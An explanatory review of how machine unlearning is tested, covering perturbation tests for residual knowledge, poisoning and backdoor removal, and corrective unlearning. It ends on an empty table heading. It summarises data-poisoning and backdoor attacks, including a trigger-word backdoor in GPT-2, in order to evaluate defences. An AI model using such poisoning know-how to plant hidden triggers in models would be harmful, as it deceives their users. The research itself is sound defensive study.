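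Hsu and colleagues add that the principle extends to the unit cube, a more realistic setting in which every pixel value is between 0 and 1. Whether it holds there depends on how the tester measures perturbations. Images whose first pixel value is below 0.5 make up half of the cube. If every pixel may change by up to 0.03, the images within reach are those whose first pixel is below 0.53, or 53% of the cube, however many other pixels there are. If the limit is instead on the perturbation's total length, Shafahi and colleagues' bound implies that at least 99.97% of the cube is within distance 1 of any given half. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

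Where the geometric argument applies, it applies equally to two models retrained with different seeds. Setting ε = δ = 0 makes only the models' distributions identical, so two individual models can still disagree, contrary to what Hsu and colleagues say. Two retrained models can disagree on 1% of the sphere, which puts a disagreement near almost every point, even though neither model was trained on the forget set. A disagreement near a deleted photograph is therefore weak evidence that the unlearned model retains information about it. A consistently higher recognition rate on randomly perturbed copies than retraining gives is better evidence, because exact unlearning and retraining must have the same average rate over many training runs.

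## What has the test found, and when does its score mislead?

Hsu and colleagues ran the perturbation test on eleven existing unlearning methods and one of their own. Each time, they removed half the training images of one class. They used three sets of images:

- CIFAR-10, with 2,000 aeroplanes in the forget set.
- Small CIFAR-5, a cut-down version with 200 training images in each of five classes and 100 aeroplanes in the forget set.
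- ImageNet-100, with 100 classes of 1,300 larger photographs each.

The score, residual knowledge, is the unlearned model's recognition rate divided by the retrained model's. The main results use 100 copies of each forget image with random Gaussian noise added, so they don't involve an attack that searches for a perturbation. Every experiment was run three times.

### Results with random noise

The table shows accuracies on CIFAR-10 before any noise is added. The last column is each forget accuracy divided by the retrained model's, which approximates the score at zero noise.

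| Model | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Forget accuracy relative to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0% | 94.8% | 1.10 |
| Retrained | 90.5% | 93.3% | 1 |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set | 100.0% | 94.3% | 1.10 |
| Last layers fine-tuned | 100.0% | 94.4% | 1.10 |
| Last layers retrained | 98.9% | 93.0% | 1.09 |
| Fine-tuned with noisy updates | 89.3% | 90.7% | 0.99 |
| SCRUB | 87.6% | 92.7% | 0.97 |
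| NegGrad+ | 86.0% | 92.0% | 0.95 |
| RURK | 85.4% | 92.6% | 0.94 |
| Gradient ascent | 38.6% | 86.0% | 0.43 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 33.6% | 88.6% | 0.37 |

Plain fine-tuning stayed close to the original model at every noise level, with a score above 1. The original model already fits the retain set almost perfectly, so more training on that set should change it little. Gradient ascent, which only raises the loss on the forget set, and selective synaptic dampening both scored below 1 even without noise. Each misclassified over 60% of the removed aeroplanes, while the retrained model misclassified under 10%. This is over-unlearning, which ordinary forget accuracy is enough to detect.

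The score can fall much further below 1 than it can rise above it. The retrained model recognises 90.5% of the forget images, so without noise no model can score above about 1.10, but a damaged model can score as low as 0. A score of 1.10 here means that the model has forgotten nothing, even though it is only slightly above 1.

The strongest evidence for the test comes from NTK, an unlearning method that treats the network as linear near its current parameters and corrects it in one step. On small CIFAR-5, its ordinary accuracies were close to the retrained model's, but its score stayed above 1 as the noise grew. In one set of results, it correctly classified 93% of the forget images without noise and 78.8% of the copies at the highest noise level, 0.0314. The retrained model correctly classified 87% and 68.8%. The gap between the two models was therefore already 6 points without noise, and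 the noise widened it to 10.

I would be cautious about this result for another reason too: the retrained model was not a clean reference.

Both networks started from one that Hsu and colleagues had trained on all of CIFAR-10, including the forget images. Retrained models also vary. They averaged 91.7% on the forget images in the main small CIFAR-5 experiment, but the one in the noise results got 87%. Measured against that model, a typical retrained model would score 91.7/87 = 1.05, nearly as high as NTK's 93/87 = 1.07.

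On ImageNet-100, fine-tuning again scored above 1, but the retrained model used as the reference was weak. It classified 68.4% of test images correctly, compared with 72.7% for the original model and 74.4% for the fine-tuned one. Removing about 650 of 130,000 photographs is unlikely to lower accuracy by four points, so the retrained model had probably trained less well. A weak reference recognises fewer copies of any photograph, which raises every other model's score.

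### The 7% figure

Hsu and colleagues write in their introduction that over 7% of CIFAR-10 forget images show residual knowledge at a perturbation size of about 0.03. This figure comes from only one method, fine-tuning with noisy updates, for which the share was 7.1% at a noise level of 0.028 and peaked at 9.3% at 0.019. For NTK on small CIFAR-5, the share reached 48%.

An image counts towards these shares if its ratio is above 1, so 51 recognised copies against 50 is enough. Comparing two retrained models would also produce such images. Neither model has an advantage, so on average as many images should have a ratio above 1 as below it. If the two models' counts differ on 40% of the images, about 20% will appear to show residual knowledge. Without a comparison between retrained models, 7% is not evidence that information survived.

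The count also seems to leave out any image if the retrained model classifies none of its copies correctly. It gives 0% for NTK at zero noise, even though NTK classified six more of the 100 images correctly than the retrained model did. NTK must therefore have correctly classified at least six images that the retrained model got wrong, and those images are the strongest candidates for residual knowledge.

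The recognition rates behind the scores give a different picture of the noisy method:

| Model (CIFAR-10) | Recognised without noise | Recognised at noise 0.0094 | Recognised at noise 0.0314 | Disagreement with retrained model at 0.0314 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 89.8% | 87.0% | 73.3% | – |
| Original | 100.0% | 99.9% | 83.4% | 25.9% |
| RURK | 88.9% | 81.6% | 38.1% | 53.1% |
| Fine-tuned with noisy updates | 86.4% | 67.7% | 9.1% | 80.1% |

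At the highest noise level, the method behind the 7% figure recognised only 9.1% of the copies, about an eighth of the retrained model's rate. Its main fault there is over-unlearning, even if a minority of images still have ratios above 1. An average score would hide that minority, and the 7% figure alone hides the over-unlearning, so a tester should report the whole spread of per-image results. (These rates don't fit the description of the main results, in which RURK suppresses recognition more than the noisy method does. The forget accuracies differ too, so the numbers may come from different runs.)

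### Results with real attacks

On small CIFAR-5, FGSM gave results like those for noise, with most methods scoring above 1. The stronger ten-step PGD attack separated the methods. NTK, SCRUB and fine-tuning with noisy updates stayed above 1, while six others, including plain fine-tuning, gradient ascent and selective synaptic dampening, scored close to 1 at every radius.

A stronger attack therefore improved some methods' scores. This may be because the attack succeeded on nearly every image in both models, which brings the ratio close to 1 regardless of what the unlearned model has retained. Plain fine-tuning also damaged the network in this experiment. Its test accuracy was 76.8%, compared with 94.8% for the retrained model, so a score of 1 can't mean that the two models behave alike.

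Smaller radii can separate the models again, but repeating an attack doesn't always add information. Standard FGSM has no random step, so 100 runs on one image with the same target label produce the same adversarial example 100 times.

### RURK trains on the quantity that the test measures

RURK fine-tunes the original model to minimise

average loss on the retain set − λ · average loss on perturbed forget images

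The minus sign rewards the model for getting the perturbed forget images wrong, and λ sets the strength of that reward. In principle, an attack first finds perturbed copies that the model still recognises. In the main experiments, Hsu and colleagues save time by using one randomly noisy copy per image, with a noise level of 0.03, whether or not the model recognises it.

Hsu and colleagues' implementation of RURK also rewards errors on the unperturbed forget images. On CIFAR-10 that term has a weight of 0.03 and the noisy term only 0.00045, so the unperturbed images probably account for most of RURK's effect. NegGrad+ has a similar objective without the noisy term, and Hsu and colleagues take its higher residual knowledge as evidence that the noisy term helps. But they ran NegGrad+ with a forget weight of 0.001, 30 times smaller than RURK's, which alone could explain the difference.

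Small CIFAR-5 provides better evidence because both terms had the same weight there. Without noise, the model still classified every forget image correctly. With noise of 0.03, its forget accuracy fell to 94.3%, closer to the retrained model's 91.7%.

RURK's objective has no stopping point. The right target is the retrained model's recognition rate, but an operator normally doesn't have it, so RURK pushes recognition down for a fixed number of passes. On CIFAR-10, it ended close to the target without noise but far below it at a noise level of 0.0314, where its recognition rate was 38.1% and the retrained model's was 73.3%. At every noise level, its predictions also differed from the retrained model's more often than the original model's did. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that RURK limits the score only from above, and they describe the extra disagreement as a trade-off.

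Their experiments with different training radii show that a method can pass the test it was trained for. At small training radii, RURK scored near 1 under noise and FGSM, but PGD could still uncover residual knowledge. Training at a radius of 0.1 made PGD much less effective. It also cut test accuracy to 87.8% and forget accuracy to 70.3%, far below the retrained model's.

If a method has been trained to improve its score on this test, a good score mainly shows that the training worked on that kind of perturbation. A bad score is still informative, because the method failed even on the kind of perturbation it was trained on. For a pass to be useful evidence, the tester needs to use perturbations that the developer did not train on, preferably from an attack designed against that particular method, and check for rates that are too low as well as too high.

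### AMUN uses adversarial examples to unlearn

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *AMUN*, use adversarial examples of the forget set as training data:

1. For each forget image, they run PGD on the original model within a small radius, and double the radius until the model gives a wrong label.
2. They keep the perturbed image together with that wrong label.
3. They fine-tune the model on these images and on the forget images with their correct labels, adding the retain set if it is available.

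The model now has to give different labels to two nearly identical images, so it becomes less confident about the forget image. A retrained model is also less confident about images it never trained on. Training on the wrong labels does little damage elsewhere because the model already gave those labels to the adversarial examples. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues replaced the adversarial examples with random points at the same distance, or replaced the wrong labels with different ones, test accuracy fell further, especially without the retain set.

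Researchers testing AMUN removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over 27 runs. Accuracy on the removed images was 95.5% after AMUN and 94.5% after retraining, while test accuracy was 93.5% and 94.3%, respectively. Without the retain set, AMUN's accuracy was 94.3% on the removed images and 91.7% on test images. Of the four other methods they tried in that setting, three produced models that still classified every removed image correctly, and the fourth left the model unusable.

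A theorem in the same paper gives some idea of when AMUN should work. It bounds the squared distance between the parameters of the unlearned and retrained models by

(squared distance from original to retrained model) + (2/β)(Lδ − C)

Here δ is the distance from the forget image to its adversarial example, L limits how fast the model's output changes, and β limits how fast the gradient changes. C is larger when the adversarial example also fools the retrained model. The bound improves on the original model's distance only if C exceeds Lδ. It assumes a convex loss and a single gradient step, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a deep network. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) concludes in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* that, in practice, AMUN depends on a smooth model and on adversarial examples that transfer from the original to the retrained model. A weak attack such as FGSM makes the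 unlearning worse because it finds adversarial examples that are farther away.

AMUN doesn't train on residual knowledge directly, but it changes the model in the region that the perturbation test samples. An attack that searches for errors may find inputs whose wrong labels AMUN reinforced, while random noise will rarely land near those inputs. Neither result would show whether the model still holds information about the image. A fairer test would search the unlearned and retrained models separately for perturbed versions of the image that each still recognizes. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues instead evaluate AMUN by its accuracy and by membership inference.

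### Perturbed forget images as a test for over-unlearning

Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, use perturbed forget images to look for damage to the classes that should stay. They study the removal of whole classes. Their metric, OU@ε, works as follows:

1. Run PGD on the original model to perturb each forget image by at most ε per pixel value. They use ε = 0.03 and three steps.
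2. Take the original model's probabilities for the perturbed image, set the removed class to zero and rescale the rest so that they add up to 1.
3. Measure how far the unlearned model's probabilities are from these, and average over all the images.

Suppose the original model classifies a perturbed image of an aeroplane as 60% aeroplane, 30% bird and 10% ship. The target drops the aeroplane class and rescales the rest to 75% bird and 25% ship. An unlearned model that gives these probabilities scores 0, and a higher score means more over-unlearning. The metric needs no retain set or retrained model, and every method is tested on the same perturbed images.

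However, the retrained model does badly on the test. On CIFAR-10 it scored 0.238, worse than seven of the nine existing methods in the comparison. The perturbations exploit weaknesses of the original model, and a network trained from scratch probably doesn't share all of them. A slightly edited version of the original is more likely to keep them, which brings its outputs closer to the target.

Accuracy on real images indicates that retraining did not damage the neighbouring classes. Ha and colleagues took the 2% of retained-class test images whose features were closest to the removed class. The retrained model classified 81.1% of them correctly, more than any unlearned model, while the original model got 57.8%. The original does poorly partly because it can still mistake these images for the removed class.

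Ha and colleagues want the removed class to stay unrecognisable while the model otherwise keeps behaving like the original, and they say the retrained model is not their standard. OU@ε suits their goal, but a low value is not evidence that a model resembles a retrained one. Their method, Spotter, scored 0.014 in one setting, about a seventeenth of the retrained model's value. Spotter's training loss includes the same comparison on separately generated PGD perturbations, so its low score has the same weakness as RURK's.

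### A forget accuracy of 0% under attack

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, also remove whole classes. For each layer, their method DAMP finds the part of the removed class's average features that the retained classes' averages can't account for. It then makes the next layer less sensitive to that direction, with stronger edits in later layers. They tested the result with FGSM and PGD:

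| Model | Retained classes, FGSM | Removed class, FGSM | Retained classes, PGD | Removed class, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.9% | 84.0% | 64.0% | 68.2% |
| Retrained | 80.2% | 0% | 66.2% | 0% |
| DAMP | 81.9% | 0% | 65.1% | 0% |
| Logit masking | 82.0% | 0% | 65.2% | 0% |
| Knowledge distillation | 80.3% | 32.4% | 63.9% | 14.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.1% | 0% | 20.0% | 0% |

Logit masking sets the removed class's output score to minus infinity, so the model can never choose that label, but it changes none of the model's weights. The network still holds everything it learned about the class, and anyone who can remove the mask can recover it. Yet logit masking's results are almost identical to DAMP's. If the tester sees only the final label, no perturbation of the input can expose the mask, so the tester needs to look inside the network.

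The score also depends on whether the attack searches for errors or for recognition of the removed class. The original model's accuracy on that class was lower under PGD than under FGSM, as one would expect from attacks that search for errors. Such attacks can't show that a model at 0% still recognises the class, and they can make incomplete forgetting look more complete. The distillation method, which trains the model towards uniform guesses on the removed class, scored 32.4% under FGSM but 14.6% under PGD. Xuan and Li's attack, which searched for recognition, raised accuracy on a removed class from 0%.

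The retained-class results are more useful, since they show that gradient ascent badly damaged the network. But they don't show that DAMP is the best method, because logit masking came slightly closer to retraining under PGD, and several methods came closer under FGSM. Hatami and colleagues also used one fixed random seed, so differences of a point or two may not be meaningful.

### Similar images in the retain set

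A high recognition rate can be a false alarm when the retain set contains images like the removed ones. If a person asks an operator to delete one photograph from a burst of ten, a model trained on the other nine will probably recognise noisy copies of the tenth. Comparing the tested model with one retrained on the same retain set avoids this mistake.

Unseen test images can't replace that retrained model here. They may have no near-duplicates in the retain set, so a model that never trained on the removed photograph could still recognise it more easily than a typical test image. The reference network's recognition rate may also be too high if its pretraining included the forget set, as on small CIFAR-5, and the test may then miss information that the unlearned model kept.

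### Changes in accuracy and robustness

An unlearned model can also score low because it has become worse at everything or more sensitive to noise. This makes the noisy fine-tuning method's 9.1% hard to interpret, because the results cover only forget images and don't show whether the network also fails on noisy copies of other aeroplanes.

A tester can check this with images of the same class that neither model trained on. Suppose the forget set is a random half of the aeroplanes, and the models recognise these shares of the noisy copies:

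| Noisy copies | Unlearned model | Retrained model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed aeroplanes | 50% | 70% | 0.71 |
| Unseen aeroplanes | 35% | 70% | 0.50 |

The unlearned model does much better on the removed aeroplanes than on unseen ones, while the retrained model performs about the same on both. Dividing the ratios gives 0.71/0.50 ≈ 1.4, which suggests that the unlearned model still holds information about the removed photographs, even though the ratio of 0.71 alone looks like a pass or even over-unlearning.

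The same control catches false alarms. If unlearning happens to make the model more robust, it might recognise 90% of the copies in both groups. The ratio is then 1.29 for both the removed and the unseen aeroplanes, and dividing one by the other gives 1.

This correction is only for traces of individual images. If an operator removes every aeroplane, knowledge of what aeroplanes look like helps the model equally on removed and unseen ones, so the division cancels the effect the tester is looking for. The tester should then compare the recognition rates directly with those of a retrained model, and use the retained classes to check for a general change in accuracy or robustness.

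### Weak attacks

An attack that finds nothing may just be a poor attack. More steps, several random starting points and several radii all help, but the tester also needs evidence that the attack can succeed. The tester could, for example, try it on a model that certainly still has the information.

One convenient way to make such a model, described by Hatami and colleagues, is to lower the removed class's bias, a constant that the last layer adds to that class's output score. The model then predicts the class less often, but its internal features don't change. Because the change in bias is finite, a perturbation may still bring the label back, which is impossible when a mask sets the score to minus infinity. If a search for such perturbations can't recover the class from this model, its failure on a properly unlearned model is weak evidence of forgetting.

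### Comparing retrained models with each other

None of these checks shows how much the score varies by chance. To measure that, a tester has to compare retrained models with one another:

1. Retrain several models on the retain set with different seeds and otherwise identical settings.
2. Produce unlearned models from original models with different seeds, because unlearning results can depend heavily on the original model.
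3. Fix the radii, the attack and the number of copies before looking at any results.
4. Give every model the same noisy copies. If the test uses a search, run it separately on each model with the same settings.
5. Compare the unlearned models' recognition rates with the spread among the retrained ones.

With 19 retrained models and one unlearned model, all 20 would be draws from the same distribution if unlearning were exact. The unlearned model's chance of having the highest rate would then be at most 1 in 20, apart from ties. A tester who tries ten radii and reports only the most striking result could raise the chance of a false alarm to as much as 50%, so the tester has to choose one radius, or a single average over all radii, before seeing the results.

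Comparing rates also avoids a bias in the ratio. Suppose one retrained model recognises 50% of the copies of an image and another recognises 80%. The score is 0.63 or 1.6, depending on which model takes the place of the unlearned one, and the average is 1.11. The average score over many such pairs is therefore above 1, even though no model was trained on the forget set.

Retraining 19 models would take five to seven hours at the training times in Lanyon and colleagues' seed study. If those models recognised between 66% and 76% of the copies, an unlearned model that recognised 73% would look normal. A score of 83% would suggest that information survived, and a score of 9% would clearly indicate over-unlearning or general damage.

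## What if the removed data was itself adversarial?

If the forget set was adversarial from the start, the tester doesn't need perturbed copies of it, because the set taught the model a behaviour the tester already knows. For example, a trigger planted in the training data teaches the model to give triggered images a label the attacker chose, and swapping the labels of cats and dogs teaches it to confuse them. The tester can measure that behaviour before and after unlearning, and check whether the model has regained the accuracy it lost because of the bad data.

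### Harmful links in a graph

This test is common in research on graph neural networks. These networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations, and pass information along the links (edges), so a wrong edge can affect the labels of many nodes. *GIF* (2023) proposes a Newton-style deletion method that also corrects for the effect on neighbouring nodes. Because the problem is nonconvex, the paper calls it "intractable to measure the unlearning efficacy through the lens of model parameters" and instead measures performance after the model forgets adversarial data.

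Good performance after an ordinary deletion does not show that a model has forgotten the data, because a method that barely changes the parameters also preserves performance. The *GIF* experiment therefore adds edges between nodes of different classes to Cora, a graph of 2,708 papers, trains on the altered graph, and then unlearns the added edges. If the unlearning method does nothing, the damage from those edges remains. Without unlearning, one network's F1 score (an average of precision and recall) fell from 0.819 to 0.760 as the "attack ratio", the amount of added edges, rose from 0.5 to 0.9. The new method recovered more of the loss than a version that ignores neighbours.

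*GIF* treats a larger gain as better unlearning, but this is right only up to a point. Deleting the added edges leaves the same clean graph however many there were, so a retrained model's score should stay flat as the attack grows. *Erase then Rectify* (2024) repeats the test and reports that several methods "maintain or even improve" their performance at higher attack ratios, but retraining would not produce that improvement. The same paper also measures the parameter distance to a retrained model, so some researchers in this field still compare parameters.

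The attack also has to do measurable harm, or a method that removes nothing will pass. *Scalable and Certifiable Graph Unlearning* (2024) reports that randomly chosen adversarial edges did not affect accuracy enough on large graphs. The experimenters instead picked a small set of test nodes and added 10,000 edges from them to nodes with other labels. *Graph Unlearning via Embedding Reconstruction* (2025) uses wrong labels instead of wrong edges, moving some training nodes to the next class in the list. Researchers still test methods by raising the attack ratio, as in *Re-understanding Graph Unlearning through Memorization* (2026).

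An attacker may still be able to infer the removed edges from a model that has regained its performance. *Lethe* (2026) tests for this, and treats closeness to a retrained model and resistance to such attacks as separate properties.

### The Interclass Confusion test

Goel and colleagues, who proved that networks with nearly identical parameters can behave very differently, built a test of this kind for image classifiers. On CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

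1. Take half of the cat images and half of the dog images in the training set, 2,000 of each.
2. Swap their labels. These 4,000 mislabelled images are the forget set.
3. Train the original model on all the data, including the swapped images.
4. Unlearn the forget set, and retrain another model without it for comparison.
5. Using the true labels, count how many cats each model calls dogs and how many dogs it calls cats, first among the forget images and then among test images.

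The count on the forget images measures memorisation of the wrong labels. The count on test images measures whether the confusion has spread to animals the model never trained on. Dividing either count by the number of cats and dogs gives the targeted error:

targeted error = (cats labelled dog + dogs labelled cat) / (all cats and dogs)

A cat image that the model classifies as a truck doesn't count toward this score, so general mistakes affect it less than they affect ordinary error. The results below are for a 110-layer network.

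| Model | Forget images confused (of 4,000) | Test images confused (of 2,000) | Overall test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,016 (75.4%) | 927 (46.4%) | 16.00% |
| Last 10 layers fine-tuned on the retain set | 1,226 (30.7%) | 335 (16.8%) | 10.24% |
| Last 50 layers fine-tuned on the retain set | 569 (14.2%) | 229 (11.5%) | 9.25% |
| Retrained | 390 (9.8%) | 184 (9.2%) | 9.33% |

The retrained model still confuses almost one animal in ten, because some cats look like dogs, so the target is that rate rather than zero. Fine-tuning the last 10 layers removed about 68% of the excess confusion on the forget images, and fine-tuning the last 50 removed about 93%. The 50-layer version matched the retrained model's overall test error but still confused 179 more of the forget images than the retrained model did.

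Methods that change only the last layer fail this test because the confusion is also in the earlier layers. The last layer sorts images by features that the earlier layers compute, and training on the swapped labels changes those features too. A new last layer can only use whatever difference between cats and dogs remains in them. Goel and colleagues could still detect confusion after retraining almost 30% of the network's layers from scratch, starting from the end. When they retrained the final half, they couldn't tell whether the information was gone or the test had become too weak to find it.

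Removing a whole class gives no such warning. A last layer retrained without aeroplanes never learns to output that label, so the model scores like a fully retrained one whatever its earlier layers contain. Giving random images random wrong labels doesn't work well either, because the errors share no pattern that would affect predictions on test images. Guo and colleagues' certified method changes only the last layer, and it can safely leave the earlier layers unchanged because they were not trained on the removed data.

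The test also identifies unlearning methods that can only erase what a model has learned. Suppose a classifier has two classes and half of the labels in each are swapped. The original model learns from contradictory labels and classifies test images little better than chance. Retraining on the correctly labelled half can produce a good classifier, so an unlearning method that aims to match the retrained model has to learn the task from the retain set.

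However, targeted error alone isn't enough to show that a model has forgotten the data. A network that guesses at random among ten labels has a targeted error of 10%, almost the same as the retrained model's. Goel and colleagues speculate that scoring below a random network might be sufficient evidence of forgetting, but masking the "cat" and "dog" outputs would also give a targeted error of zero. Overall test error would reveal the mask, since the model would get every cat and dog wrong. Goel and colleagues describe passing the test as necessary for a method that claims to handle any deletion, but not as a guarantee.

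### Poisoning attacks

Swapped labels are a crude attack. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, used more sophisticated ones. They poisoned the training data, trained a model, measured the effect, gave the unlearning method every poisoned example as the forget set, and measured again. They tested eight methods on a CIFAR-10 classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model, and allowed each method up to 10% of the original training compute. The attacks had different aims:

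- An indiscriminate attack perturbs training images so that training settles on a model with poor accuracy overall.
- A targeted attack called Witches' Brew slightly perturbs training images, without changing their labels, so that the model misclassifies particular test images.
- A backdoor attack on the language model ties a trigger word to a wrong answer.
- Gaussian poisoning adds random noise that has little effect on accuracy but leaves a measurable trace.

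Against the indiscriminate attack, the measure of success is simply test accuracy. These are the results on CIFAR-10 after ten passes of unlearning:

| Model | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (poisoned) | 81.67% | 77.20% | 69.62% |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set | 87.71% | 87.57% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 85.48% | 85.45% | 84.15% |
| Last layers fine-tuned | 71.20% | 72.69% | 63.80% |
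| Last layers retrained | 49.90% | 50.65% | 43.26% |
| NegGrad+ and gradient ascent | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Retrained | 89.24% | 89.24% | 89.24% |

Plain fine-tuning recovered 80% to 87% of the lost accuracy. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB "completely fails" against this attack, but in their results it recovered between half and three quarters of the loss. They also list results for retraining at two, four, six and eight passes, and retraining beat every unlearning method each time. If those results come from retraining runs of those lengths, unlearning saved no computation here.

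No method removed every kind of poison. Fine-tuning did much worse against the targeted attack, typically leaving the chosen test images misclassified while overall accuracy looked fine. Gradient ascent weakened the effects of the targeted and Gaussian poisons on the image classifier, although in the indiscriminate test the model's accuracy had fallen to chance.

Gaussian poisoning shows how influence can remain without visible harm. The tester adds random noise ξ, with standard deviation s, to a training image, keeps its correct label and stores ξ. After unlearning, the tester computes g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the clean image, and then

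I = (g · ξ) / (s‖g‖)

If the model never trained on the noise ξ, the direction of g is independent of ξ, and I follows a standard normal distribution. Training on ξ raises the mean of I above 0. The tester can compare the mean with 0, so they don't need a retrained model.

Pawelczyk and colleagues report how often I exceeds a level that fresh noise exceeds only 1% of the time. This makes traces look smaller than they are. If training shifted the mean to 0.4, the rate would rise only from 1% to about 2.7%. But with 750 poisoned images and independent values of I, the average would have a standard error of about 0.04, so a shift of 0.4 would be easy to detect. None of the methods fully removed the Gaussian poison, even though most did well on a standard membership inference test.

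Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two explanations for the failures. One is that poison moves a model further than ordinary data does, so undoing the change takes more steps than the budget allows. The other is that poison moves the model in directions that the clean data doesn't affect, so fine-tuning on the retain set can't undo the change, as with the weight b in the earlier two-weight example. They found support for both explanations in linear and logistic regression, but it is harder to establish whether the same thing happens throughout a deep network, because parameter distances mean less there.

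Other poisons are much easier to remove. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared 23 unlearning methods, again with all the poison known. Its backdoor attack added a small patch to the corner of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and labelled them all as class 0. Most methods neutralised the backdoor and kept the model accurate. The retrained model still gave about 10% of triggered test images the attacker's label, because 10% of them really belonged to class 0, so the target attack success rate was 10%.

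Swapped labels gave less consistent results. With 2,500 mislabelled images, four methods restored test accuracy on the affected class but still gave many of the forget images their false labels. With 5,000, three of those four did well on both measures. NIU, an entry in the 2023 unlearning competition, was among the best methods against the smaller label attack but did not remove the backdoor. Success against one attack therefore does not reliably predict success against another, even with the same network and dataset.

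### When the operator finds only some of the poison

So far the forget set has contained all the bad data, but an operator who inspects a random sample of a large dataset will find only some of it. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) use the term "corrective unlearning" for repairing a model when only some of the bad data has been identified. They measure accuracy against the true labels on affected inputs, such as test images with the trigger, and accuracy on everything else.

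In one experiment, 500 of CIFAR-10's training images were given a white patch covering 0.3% of the pixels and labelled as class 0. Retraining without the identified images brought no improvement until the operator had found at least 80% of the poisoned ones. With more than 100 poisoned images still in the retain set, the new model learned to associate the patch with class 0 again.

Selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget set, removed the trigger even when the operator had found only 10% of the poison. It doesn't train on the contaminated retain set, so it can't relearn the trigger. However, accuracy on other images fell by 8.94 percentage points on average, and the method did nothing against swapped cat and dog labels. Goel and colleagues compared each weight's importance for the forget set with its importance for the retain set. The ratio reached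 about 800 for a few weights with the trigger but stayed below 200 with swapped labels, which suggests that the confusion was spread over too many weights for the method to single out.

This makes the retrained model the wrong reference for the test. Exact unlearning of 50 identified images would leave the influence of the other 450 in place, and the backdoor would survive. That outcome fully satisfies the (ε, δ) definition but doesn't repair the model. A method that removes the backdoor produces models that retraining on the remaining data would almost never produce, so a test for indistinguishability would reject it. The tester should instead compare against a model trained without any of the poison. Researchers can train one because they planted the poison, but an operator can't. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) makes the same point about retraining and adds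 that repair gets harder as the identified share falls.

*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) improves on selective synaptic dampening, which compares each weight's importance for the forget set with its importance for the retain set. If the estimate for the retain set is wrongly close to zero, the ratio of the two becomes huge and the method shrinks a weight that the model needs. *Potion* changes the importance formula to produce fewer extreme values. It decides how strongly to shrink the weights by measuring how far the model has forgotten the identified poison, then goes somewhat further to allow for undetected poison.

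| Method | Poison healed | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Potion | 93.72% | 1.41% |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 83.41% | 5.68% |
| Retraining without the identified poison | 40.68% | – |

Healing requires the model to give a poisoned image its true label, not just to forget the attacker's label. These averages cover CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 0.2% to 2% of the data poisoned and anywhere from one to all of the poisoned images identified. The average for retraining therefore combines cases where retraining should work perfectly with cases where it hardly works.

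Corrective unlearning seems to be harder for existing methods on graphs. In *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories*, Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found that graph unlearning methods failed even when they were given all the manipulated data. Their tests differ from those in *GIF*, which may explain the apparent contradiction between the results. Their attacks confuse two particular classes, and they measure accuracy on those classes, whereas an overall F1 score could hide the remaining damage. Their method, Cognac, inverts the features of the identified nodes and finds the nearby nodes whose outputs change most. It then moves those nearby nodes' representations away from the identified nodes and towards their other neighbours, alternating this with training that undoes the effect of the old labels. With 5% of the manipulated data identified, Cognac did better than retraining without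 that 5% and came close to a model trained on fully corrected data.

Sometimes the operator has noticed a strange prediction but hasn't found any poisoned training data. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from one such test image. It estimates how much each training example contributed to the prediction, then gives the image a random label, blurs or rotates it, and estimates again. The contributions of poisoned examples drop consistently under many such changes, while those of clean examples show no clear trend. The examples whose contributions drop consistently become the forget set.

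A forget set found this way can include clean images by mistake. Li and colleagues report that SCRUB and selective synaptic dampening lose a lot of accuracy if it includes many, while retraining and fine-tuning still work well. However, retraining does not tolerate missed poisoned images, whereas selective synaptic dampening does, at least for simple triggers. The better choice between these two therefore depends on whether the operator's detector tends to flag clean images or miss poisoned ones.

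### Adversarial examples that made the model robust

If a developer added adversarial examples to make a model more robust, losing some of that robustness can be the correct result of forgetting them. Whether high accuracy under attack is a good sign therefore depends on how much robustness the model would learn from the retain set alone.

Suppose a classifier gets 50% of test images right under a PGD attack, but only 35% after unlearning. If the operator removed every adversarial example and kept only clean images, a retrained model might score 3%. The unlearned model would then still have most of the robustness it gained from the removed data, which is a sign of incomplete forgetting even though robustness is desirable. If the operator instead removed only 5% of the images and the developer's procedure still trains on adversarial versions of the rest, a retrained model might score 48%.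 The unlearned model's 35% would then suggest over-unlearning or general damage.

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, used a gradient-based unlearning method to remove a random 2% to 10% of the training images from models trained on adversarial examples. Accuracy under FGSM, PGD and a third attack fell substantially. They attribute this to robust training's heavy reliance on its data. Even perfect unlearning might cause some of the drop, since adversarial training on less data would probably also produce a less robust model. Measuring how much of the drop is damage from the unlearning method would require a comparison with a model retrained without the removed images, using the same adversarial procedure.

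An attacker can also choose which images to delete. In Zhao and colleagues' attack, the attacker picks an image for the model to misclassify, then requests the deletion of training images that are close to it in the model's feature space and lie in the direction of the planned perturbation. This leaves the target in a region with little training data, where a small perturbation is more likely to succeed. The attacker never alters the training data. Exact unlearning would also have to remove these images, so a successful attack doesn't prove the unlearning method is faulty.

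### What a high score means

| What the operator removed | Score after unlearning | What a high score suggests | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
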